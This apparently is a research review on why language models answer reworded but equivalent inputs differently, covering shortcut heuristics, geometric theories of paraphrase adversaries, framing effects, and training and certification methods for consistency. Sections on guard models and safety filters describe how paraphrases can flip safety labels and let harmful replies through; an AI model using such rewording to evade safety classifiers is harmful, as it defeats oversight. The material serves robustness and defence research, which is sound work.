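No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on reworded questions with known answers while repeating the original questions as a control. Nor does anyone seem to have searched for the worst rewording against these models under a strict test of equivalence. Sharma and colleagues chose small, fast models to save computing power and leave open whether large reasoning models fail in the same way. Subasic and colleagues included GPT-5.1, but they compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's, not across different wordings. A new test would also need harder questions than most of these studies used, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to be inconsistent.

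## Why does a model treat equivalent sentences differently?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn to rely on features of wording that usually accompany the right answer, and fail when a paraphrase changes those features but not the meaning. A geometric theory describes when rewording can move a sentence across a model's decision boundary. Some sensitivity to wording may also be reasonable, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same changed answer.

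### Shortcuts in entailment data

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data, which may have little to do with meaning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an early example. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can get this right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. But the same rule gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

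McCoy and colleagues call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic, and they also studied two narrower versions. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

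When they apply, all three heuristics usually give the right answer on training data. In MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, 2,158 examples fit the overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could label them correctly with another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern. For each of the narrower heuristics, the examples that fit outnumber the exceptions by more than 17 to 1.

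To test whether classifiers had learned these heuristics, the researchers built HANS, a set of 30,000 simple sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had shown that BERT handles subject–verb agreement well. The likely explanation is that BERT could tell the two sentences apart but that training on MNLI did little to make it do so. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for a BERT classifier with ordinary training, which scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap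 is misleading.

These failures are over-invariance, in which a model ignores a change of meaning. The same reliance on word overlap can also create paraphrase adversaries by making a model react to a harmless rewording. If someone rewords "The actor paid the judge" as "The actor gave the judge money", the hypothesis shares fewer words with the premise, so a classifier that relies on overlap is less likely to answer "entailment".

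Other shortcuts use only the hypothesis. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small classifier reached 89.4% accuracy on SNLI when given both sentences and 61.6% when given only the hypothesis. Guessing would give about 33%, so the wording of the hypothesis must often hint at the label. Zhao and colleagues' latent search rewrote SNLI hypotheses, and it may have changed some predictions by adding or removing such hints.

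### Sentence patterns and subjects

Language models train on far more varied text than MNLI, but they can still learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb, whereas an SCPN template describes phrases. In one example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

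To study this effect under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 prompts about facts from Wikipedia. The facts concerned places, people, organisations and creative works, and each type had its own template. For example, a prompt about a country named a place and continued "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country. They then altered the prompts in several ways and also tried each fact with a template from another domain. The table shows how often the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer.

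| Prompt | 1B, usual domain | 1B, other domain | 13B, usual domain | 13B, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms, same template | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, same template | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same template | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase, new template | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference in the usual domain, so the template apparently outweighed part of the meaning. But accuracy collapsed when the words were random, so the template did not outweigh everything. The last row is the closest to a paraphrase adversary. Rewording a prompt into a new structure lowered the small model's accuracy by 40 percentage points but the large one's by only 10.

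The drop in the other domain is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because the researchers deliberately made every prompt vague so that the words would not reveal the domain. If a prompt says only that a person "has an association with" something, the right answer could be an occupation, a religion or a birthplace. The template was the best clue to which one was correct, so a sensible learner would use it. The experiment shows that models learn links between templates and subjects when the data contain them, but not how strong such links are after ordinary training.

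Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. After synonym changes, GPT-4o labelled the sentiment of short texts correctly 69% of the time with templates they classed as in-domain and 36% with cross-domain templates. For structural paraphrases, it scored 75% and 57%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both domains after synonym changes.

However, the researchers classed a template as in-domain for a given text if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A template that worked will often still work after a few words change, so any model that consistently does better with some templates would show a gap between the two groups, whatever the cause. The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they don't know what data those models were trained on. They also did not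 test reasoning models.

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside models. The researchers found that models represented the content of a request in much the same way across grammatical forms, but that their decision about how to respond depended partly on a feature for grammatical form. They linked this to unbalanced training data.

### Familiar wording

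A simpler kind of shortcut is to do better with common phrases. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examined science questions where rewording the answer options made a small model's correct answer wrong or its wrong answer correct. In English, several of the answers that became wrong had originally benefited from a short, common term such as "mutualism". The paper concludes that whether rewording helps or hurts depends on how well the original phrasing matched the model's training data.

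*Adam's Law* (2026) therefore recommends using the most frequent of several paraphrases. It estimates a sentence's frequency from the frequencies of its words, ignoring their order. Frequency measured this way might explain why a rare synonym causes errors, but not why a classifier fails when a phrase moves to the front of a sentence, because the words stay nearly the same and the estimate barely changes.

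Grammar can be unfamiliar too. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that models failed more often on school mathematics problems with complex sentences, and that restructuring the sentences corrected some of the wrong answers. The corrections are better evidence that grammar matters than the higher failure rate is, because complex sentences may tend to describe harder problems.

### Distances inside the model

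Shortcuts explain which features of a sentence a model responds to. Whether the response is large enough to change the output also depends on how close the model was to giving another answer. Geometry can describe both the response and this closeness, because a language model turns its input into vectors and calculates its output from them.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start with two prompts that mean the same thing and are represented inside the model by vectors h₀ and h₁. If the vectors are close together, then approximately

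|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the change in the log probability of the next token y. The right side is the steepness of that log probability times the distance between the vectors. If a model placed the vectors of equivalent prompts close together, the right side would be small and the outputs would have to be similar.

Liu and Chu found the opposite in models with up to 4 billion weights. In one version of Llama 3.2, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. An image classifier tended to bring pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. The comparison is uneven because they rescaled the image vectors to length 1 but apparently not the language model's. The growth of the whole right side is better evidence, because rescaling the vectors would change the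 distance and the steepness in opposite directions.

A high upper limit allows a large change in output but does not cause one. Liu and Chu therefore forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This supports a causal role for the distance between the vectors, although giving the later layers the same vector was likely to have some effect.

### Two models that disagree about distance

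Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, consider a typical attack, in which a reference model measures similarity and another model is the target. The reference model turns each sentence into a vector, and the attacker may use any rewording whose reference vector lies within a distance η of the original's. The target model turns the same sentences into different vectors, which determine its prediction. The attacker looks for a rewording that barely changes the reference vector but greatly changes the target vector.

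To use calculus, the theory treats rewording as a continuous change u, with u = 0 for the original sentence. J_P and J_M are matrices of the rates at which the reference and target vectors change with u. Define

A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P

For small changes, the target vector moves a squared distance of about uᵀAu and the reference vector about uᵀBu. The attacker's problem is then to maximise uᵀAu while keeping uᵀBu ≤ η². The solution depends on

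λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu / uᵀBu)

This is the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution. The target vector can move at most η√λ*.

Moving far is not enough to change a prediction, because the movement must also be in a direction that the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier calculates a score wᵀm + b from the target vector m, where w has length 1, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin γ is the absolute value of the original score, which is also the distance from m to the boundary. Define

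Σ_w = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀw

In this simplified model, an allowed rewording can flip the prediction exactly when

η√Σ_w > γ

Σ_w cannot exceed λ*. So if η√λ* is at most γ, no allowed rewording can flip the prediction. If it is greater, whether a flip is possible depends on w.

Take a sentence that can change in two ways, along axis 1 and axis 2. The target responds equally to both, so J_M and A are the identity matrix. The reference is only a fifth as sensitive along axis 2, so B = diag(1, 0.04). With a budget η of 0.1, the allowed changes satisfy

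u₁² + 0.04u₂² ≤ 0.01

A change along axis 1 alone can reach 0.1, while one along axis 2 alone can reach 0.5 because 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01. We can compare three classifiers that use different directions and all have a margin of 0.3.

| Direction w | Σ_w | Farthest move along w | Can the prediction flip? | Smallest budget for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), axis 1 only | 1 | 0.10 | No | 0.300 |
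| (0.8, 0.6), mixed | 9.64 | 0.31 | Yes, barely | 0.097 |
| (0, 1), axis 2 only | 25 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.060 |

λ* is 25 in every row, since it does not depend on w. It shows how far the target vector could move but not whether that movement affects the prediction.

The condition also separates two reasons why a paraphrase can change a model's answer. The model may be close to the boundary because it was uncertain to begin with (a small γ), or it may respond strongly to a change that the reference hardly detects (a large Σ_w). The first reason probably applies to many questions about facts the model has learned only weakly.

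### What the theory assumes

If axis 2 is formality, a more formal version of a sentence keeps its meaning, so a change in the target's answer is an error. If axis 2 is the presence of "not", the reference incorrectly treats the two sentences as similar, and the change in the target's answer may be correct. The matrices and the predicted flip are the same in both cases. Because the theory uses the reference as a stand-in for meaning, it measures how much the two models differ but not which of them is correct.

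Some similarity scores nearly ignore word order. A reference that ignored it completely would assign zero distance to a swap of subject and object, and if the target responded to the swap, the ratio that defines λ* would be infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude such cases or add a small constant to B.

The other major assumption is that paraphrases vary smoothly. Real sentences change by whole words, so a direction that looks dangerous in the equations may not lead to any actual sentence. In one test, the researchers replaced each word with a blend of words, which can change gradually. The linear approximation worked well up to a reference distance of about 0.03, a range that contained none of the real paraphrases in their experiments. The closest were about 0.25 away, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.97.

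### The test on financial sentences

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences positive, negative or neutral. They used Sentence-BERT as the reference. They chose 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly and that all the human annotators had labeled the same way. They obtained usable paraphrases for 185 of them, typically about 35 each.

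For each sentence, they calculated the smallest budget at which the theory predicts a flip, γ/√Σ_w. Sentences with low values were more fragile, as predicted. The AUC for predicting whether a sentence had a flipping paraphrase within the median distance was 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The rank correlation between the predicted budget and the actual distance to the nearest flipping paraphrase was 0.58.

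These figures probably overstate how well the theory would predict new attacks. The researchers estimated Σ_w from the same paraphrases whose effects they then predicted, so a large change in FinBERT's score automatically raised the estimate. A stricter test would estimate Σ_w from one set of paraphrases and predict the effects of another. It would also compare the results with predictions from the margin γ alone, since sentences near the boundary should be easier to flip under almost any theory.

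The theory predicted that 97% of the sentences could flip at the largest budgets, but the available paraphrases flipped only 39%. Part of the gap arises because a few dozen paraphrases can easily miss the direction that would flip the prediction. The rest comes from the approximation, which lets the attacker combine the effects of several paraphrases in any proportion, even if no actual sentence has the combined effect. The predicted budget is therefore more useful for ranking sentences by fragility than for estimating how many will fail.

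The experiment also suggests that FinBERT avoids the worst case, in which the classification would depend on the direction where rewording can move the model's internal vector farthest. The vector could typically move five to eleven times as far in that direction as in the one that affects the classification, depending on how the researchers modelled rewording.

### Why a failed search proves little

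A successful search produces a sentence that anyone can check, but a failed search shows only that the sentences it tried did not work. In the worked example, an attacker could try a thousand paraphrases along axis 1 and fail because none moves the target by more than 0.1, while a single paraphrase along axis 2 could cross the margin of 0.3.

A failure would be strong evidence if the candidates closely covered every allowed change, but the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. With 32 directions, as in some of the FinBERT experiments, halving the spacing between candidates takes about 2³² (4 billion) times as many. An attacker who knows which direction matters needs far fewer, if real sentences lie along it. For FinBERT, the largest gap between usable paraphrases along that direction was typically about 83% of the budget.

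As with other attacks, the success rate rose with the number of attempts. With four paraphrases per sentence, at most 11% of FinBERT's predictions flipped, and with 25, up to 31% did.

### Wording as evidence

So far, a changed answer has counted as an error whenever two sentences entail each other. But speakers convey more than their sentences entail. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent sentences are not always information equivalent.

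The idea comes from research on framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same facts are described differently. For instance, people rate beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that this violates description invariance, a basic rule of rational choice under which equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision.

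Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, reply that speakers don't choose descriptions at random. They tend to mention whatever stands out, so they are more likely to cite a research team's success rate if they find the team impressive. Suppose that half of all teams are impressive, and that speakers cite the success rate for 80% of impressive teams and 40% of the others. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing the wording = odds before × 0.80 / 0.40

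The probability that the team is impressive rises from 50% to 67% if the speaker cites the success rate, and falls to 25% if the speaker cites the failure rate. Both statements can describe the same record, but a listener who ignored the choice of wording would lose information.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether people make such inferences. They gave 597 adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. One version said that girls do as well as boys, which subtly makes boys the standard, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. The researchers then asked which group was naturally better at mathematics. Among people who did not cite these statements as a reason for their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

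People who scored higher on a separate test of inferring a speaker's beliefs from word order were more likely to choose the group that the sentence used as its standard. The same relationship appeared with groups that have no mathematical stereotype, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that the effect comes from understanding language well, even though the resulting belief is false.

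Fisher's *Meaning and framing* discusses a further dispute over whether such information is part of a sentence's meaning or only what a listener infers from its use. If it is part of the meaning, the two sentences aren't equivalent and can't form a paraphrase adversary.

### When wording should stop mattering

Pretraining gives language models a particular reason to use wording as evidence. They learn to predict how a text continues, and a casually worded question tends to get a different kind of reply from a formal one, so a model that ignored the difference would make worse predictions. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) describes how models infer a user's background from cues in a prompt and adapt their answers. If someone asks for help with "maths homework", a model might reasonably guess that they attend school in Britain and use British terms.

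This can justify a change of tone, detail or vocabulary, but not a different solution to the same equation. Once the model has all the relevant facts, the wording should add nothing:

P(correct answer | facts, wording) = P(correct answer | facts)

*FramingQA* (2026) counts something as a framing effect only if the question's phrasing changes while the evidence and the fact it establishes stay the same. GPT-4.1 solved some school mathematics problems in one wording but not another, and nothing it could infer about the speaker would justify the difference.

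Many decisions fall between these extremes because the model has only some of the facts. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), each model chose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. Before choosing, it could open up to four of seven cards with more information. If the models used the wording only to make up for missing facts, extra information should have weakened its effect. The effect persisted in most models, and two kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the gain and loss descriptions.

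The test isn't decisive. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so where the gap shrank, the models may have been moving towards the safe option under both descriptions. Sher and McKenzie also leave open whether their argument applies to choices between gains and losses. The six models answered without extended reasoning, and the paper cites other recent work in which this kind of framing had little effect on reasoning models.

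### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts different results when researchers change something other than the wording.

| Test | Learned shortcut | Geometry | Wording as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the suspected cue but change the correct answer | The old answer tends to remain | Depends on how far the target vector moves | The answer should change |
| Retrain with the cue no longer linked to the answer | The effect should shrink | It shrinks if the margin grows or Σ_w falls | It remains if the wording is still informative |
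| State that a coin toss chose the wording | The effect should remain | The effect should remain | The effect should disappear |
| Estimate γ and Σ_w from separate paraphrases | No specific prediction | They should predict which inputs flip | No specific prediction |

The coin toss is the most direct test of whether a model treats wording as evidence, because a randomly chosen wording gives no information about the speaker. The test would work only if the model understood and believed the statement about the coin toss, so researchers would first need to check that the model could draw the right conclusion in a simple case.

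The direction of the errors also helps identify their cause. Rewording should push a model's answers in different directions on different questions if the model is merely unstable near a boundary, but consistently in one direction if it relies on a shortcut or an inference about the speaker. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found such consistent errors in simple number comparisons, where the correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal". The numbers alone determine the answer, so an inference about the speaker could not justify these errors. A learned association between certain words and certain answers is the more likely cause.

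The geometric explanation is compatible with the other two. If a model learns in training that a grammatical pattern signals a particular answer, changing the pattern will move the model's internal vector in a direction that affects the output, so Σ_w will be large. Σ_w would also be large if the model had learned a sensible inference from wording. Researchers can use the equations to identify inputs where a small rewording has a large effect, but they need the other tests to find out why.

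## Can training make a model invariant to paraphrase, and should it?

Training can make a model noticeably more consistent when a text is reworded, but no method has made one fully invariant, and the gains are less reliable for kinds of rewording absent from training. Invariance is also a poor goal on its own, because a model can achieve it by giving the same wrong answer every time or by ignoring changes in meaning.

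The simplest remedy is to add paraphrases to the training data. Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the broken rate, but Iyyer and colleagues measured the reduction only on templates used in training. A stronger test of any remedy would use kinds of rewording absent from training and search for new adversaries against the trained model, since retesting on old adversaries only shows whether known failures have been fixed.

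### Paraphrasing before answering

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small language models to paraphrase a multiple-choice question before answering it. The instructions also tell the model to check that the same option is still correct after paraphrasing. The questions cover general knowledge and mathematics, and each has three wordings: the original, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

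The model answers each wording eight times, with the options shuffled, so its accuracy on one wording can be anything from 0/8 to 8/8. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all the questions and converts it into a score:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A higher score means more consistency, and each extra point means half the deviation.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | XParaCon before | XParaCon after |
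|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 2.66 | 2.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B | General knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.49 | 4.86 |

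Consistency and accuracy usually both improved. In mathematics, however, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points, about as much as most models lose when school mathematics problems are reworded, though Choi calls the drop minor.

Llama's gain in consistency is probably overstated. Choi built the dataset from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently, so its starting score was unusually low and almost any change to the model would tend to raise it. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to choose the questions, and they improved much less on general knowledge. The fine-tuned models also received a prompt to paraphrase at test time, which the original models did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

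The same two systems generated the paraphrases for training and testing, and Choi did not search for new adversaries. The fine-tuned models may therefore have adapted to patterns specific to those two systems.

A model can become more consistent by getting more answers wrong. In an invented example of this, a model answers four questions, each worded three ways.

| Question | Wordings answered correctly before training | Wordings answered correctly after training |
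|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Before training, the results are mixed on three of the four questions, and 9 of the 12 answers (75%) are right. After training, no question has mixed results, but only 6 answers (50%) are right. The average standard deviation falls from 0.35 to 0, so XParaCon rises from 1.5 to infinity. Higher consistency also accompanies lower accuracy in the real results, though less extremely. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral had a higher XParaCon than Llama but got only 34% of the mathematics answers right, compared with Llama's 74%.

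### Consistency without labels

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, worked on guard models, which are classifiers that score a chatbot's reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Their training needs no human labels. A small language model writes paraphrases of each reply and then judges which of them are equivalent to it. The guard model scores the accepted ones, and training pulls the scores p₁ to pₙ towards a shared target p̂ by minimising

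(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This formula doesn't reward correct answers, so the choice of target matters a lot. When the researchers used the mean score as the target, the guard models drifted towards labelling everything safe. Their labels changed less often, but their accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled replies fell by roughly 1%.

The researchers' preferred target depends on how the scores are spread. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), find the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, and calculate the skewness:

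(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Positive skewness means that a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and the target is then the 25th percentile. The target is the 75th percentile when the skewness is negative and roughly the 40th when it is near 0. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.54, and using it as the target would teach the model that the reply is safe. Because the skewness is positive, the target is 0.25 and the model learns that the reply is unsafe.

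A label flips when at least one paraphrase of a reply falls on the other side of 0.5. The table shows the results with the skew-based target.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
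| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Flip rates fell for every model, and accuracy rose for all but one. The smaller ShieldGemma ended with the lowest flip rate but was wrong on about half of the human-labelled replies.

Pinneri and Louizos sort the replies into unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups by the model's original score. These flip rates average the three groups with equal weight, so they are not the share of all replies that flipped. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the groups' rates before training were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. The safe group must have been large, because its rate of 0.06% for the larger Granite model is possible only with more than 1,500 replies. A flip was therefore already rare for most replies. The average is still useful as a warning about the unsafe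 group, where a flip can let a harmful reply through.

The groups also change when the scores change. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. It can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't create or remove a flip. Yet the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%, presumably because many stable replies moved into that group. Some of the improvement after training could come from the same regrouping. A flip rate over all replies would avoid the problem.

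The equivalence judge is another weak point. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. Accepting only its most confident decisions raised this to 92% but discarded more than 90% of the good pairs. Even the paper's opening example is doubtful as a paraphrase. A guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, but only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe.

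Training on faulty paraphrase pairs can teach a model to ignore real differences. One of the paper's test pairs is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The first excludes everyone, while the second excludes only people without permission. LLaMA Guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training and 0.12 and 0.44 after, so both now count as unsafe. The labels now match, but the second is wrong because that sentence is a harmless one about security.

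Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases in unfamiliar styles, namely Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate language. After training, flip rates fell for all six models in the unsafe group but rose for three of the six in the safe group, including from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite model. The larger LLaMA Guard still flipped on 75% of ambiguous replies, compared with 84% before training. So the training carries over only partly to new styles. The researchers did not search for adversaries, and they say their method addresses natural variation, not attacks.

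### Searching inside the model during training

Training on written paraphrases depends on someone finding the right ones. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) avoid this by adding a vector δ to the model's internal representation of a request instead of rewording it. They treat the result as a "latent continuous paraphrase". They started from an experiment with Llama 2 13B, in which the most damaging paraphrases tended to lie farther from the original request in the model's internal space, though the correlation between distance and loss of quality was modest (0.36).

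The training has two loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and looks for the largest δ that satisfies a constraint:

maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

J is the language-modelling loss, which is high when the model finds the training answer improbable. To enforce the constraint, the researchers minimise

−‖δ‖ + λ(|J(δ) − J(0)| − ε)

and raise the weight λ whenever the loss changes by more than ε. The outer loop then holds δ fixed and updates the model to lower J(δ), so that it learns to produce the right answer from the shifted representation.

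The constraint is meant to preserve meaning by keeping the training answer about as probable as before. But two different questions can share an answer, so a shifted vector could satisfy the constraint without representing the same question. The constraint also excludes real paraphrase adversaries, which make the right answer much less probable and so would raise J by more than ε. The inner loop therefore finds distant points that are still fairly harmless, and the method relies on these to prepare the model for harmful ones. The constraint does seem to help, since removing it lowered the worst-case score in one experiment from 4.98% to 1.56%.

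For the main test, the researchers used Cao and colleagues' everyday requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases. The win rate is the probability that a GPT-4o-mini judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| Base model | Method | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 47.24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Penalty for inconsistent outputs | 3.09% | 11.64% | 37.76% |
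| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.99% | 15.48% | 49.79% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.01% | 12.62% | 43.62% |
| Mistral 7B | Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 1.59% | 14.05% | 41.93% |

Fu and Barez report worst-case gains of about 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain is for Llama 2 13B, on only 40 requests. The smallest, 0.55 points for Llama 3, is hard to distinguish from noise. In their experiment on removing the constraint, they list the full method on Llama 3 at 4.98% instead of 1.99%, and this difference between two results for the same method is much larger than the gain.

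The second row of the table shows a gain in consistency with a loss of quality. Penalising Llama 3 for giving different outputs to paraphrases produced the best worst-case score of the three methods, but its average and best scores fell. Latent adversarial paraphrasing kept the average up and improved the model a little, but didn't make it less sensitive to wording. The gap between its best and worst wordings grew slightly, from 45.8 to 47.8 points.

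This method has the advantage of training without written paraphrases, so every paraphrase in the test was new to the model. But the test used a fixed set of paraphrases, and Fu and Barez did not run a new search against the trained models. Since training already involves a search inside the model, a fresh search over actual sentences is an obvious next test.

### Proving that no adversary exists

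A failed search for an adversary is weak evidence that none exists, so certification instead proves that a classifier gives the same label everywhere in a region of vectors. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2u₁ − u₂ + 0.5 and answers "yes" if it is positive. If u₁ and u₂ can each vary between −0.1 and 0.1, the lowest score is 0.2, so the answer is "yes" throughout the region. If they can vary between −0.2 and 0.2, the lowest score is −0.1 and the proof fails. Finding such limits for real classifiers requires specialised software, but wider regions are harder to certify for the same reason.

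Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, applied this to two safety filters, one that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one that recognises medical questions. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a small classifier labels the vector. The researchers certified three kinds of region and counted how many altered sentences fell inside each kind. Most alterations were misspellings and small word edits, but the medical set also included some rewritten sentences.

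| Region around each sentence | Medical: regions certified | Medical: altered sentences inside | Machine identity: regions certified | Machine identity: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube | 97.9% | 0.09% | 88.7% | 1.95% |
| Cube ten times as wide | 5.0% | 28.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Box around altered versions | 50.1% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 47.7% |

The tiny cubes had excellent certification rates, but in the medical data they contained just 10 of 11,209 altered sentences, so the proofs apply to almost none of the rewordings. Boxes drawn around several altered versions of a sentence did better than the wider cubes on both certification and coverage, but the verifier certified far fewer of them than of the tiny cubes. The last column for each filter counts sentences in all the regions, certified or not, so the share with a proven label is smaller than that column shows.

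A region leaves out some paraphrases, which the proof then does not cover. Most points inside any region correspond to no sentence, but some can correspond to sentences with other meanings. If two paraphrases have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 0), where the encoder may have put an unrelated sentence. Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the sentences more tightly, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

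In their example, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks, "are you one?" A language model rewrote this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector falls inside the certified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. The proof is still correct, because it concerns vectors and the mistake occurs when the encoder turns sentences into vectors.

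Casadio and colleagues also trained classifiers on the most damaging point they could find in each region. With a stronger verifier, this raised the share of certified boxes from 62% to 82% for medical questions and from 12% to 45% for questions about machine identity. Some of the benefit carried over to other kinds of change, as a medical classifier trained on regions built from misspellings reached 77% on boxes built from rewritten sentences. Simply adding rewritten sentences to the training data lowered the medical figure to 38%, so the improvement came from the worst-case training.

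Training reduced the machine-identity filter's precision (the share of flagged sentences that were relevant) by an amount that depended on the encoder. With the largest encoder, precision fell from 97% to 60%, while recall (the share of relevant questions the filter caught) rose from 87% to nearly 100%. If the two classes are equally common in the test set, as they are in the full dataset, the filter wrongly flagged about 3% of unrelated sentences before training and about 66% afterwards. With the smallest encoder, precision fell only from 96% to 85%. A designer might accept some false alarms, since failing to admit that a chatbot is a machine is a worse error. But a filter that flagged every sentence would pass every certification test of this kind, so a high certification rate should be reported together with precision.

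### The same words with a different meaning

A model also has to detect small changes in wording that alter the meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but "Flights from Florida to New York" uses the same words as the first phrase and describes a different journey. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built PAWS, a dataset of such pairs. They swapped words within real sentences, used a language model to select the fluent results, and added back-translations to supply more true paraphrases. People corrected or rejected clumsy sentences from the swaps, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase.

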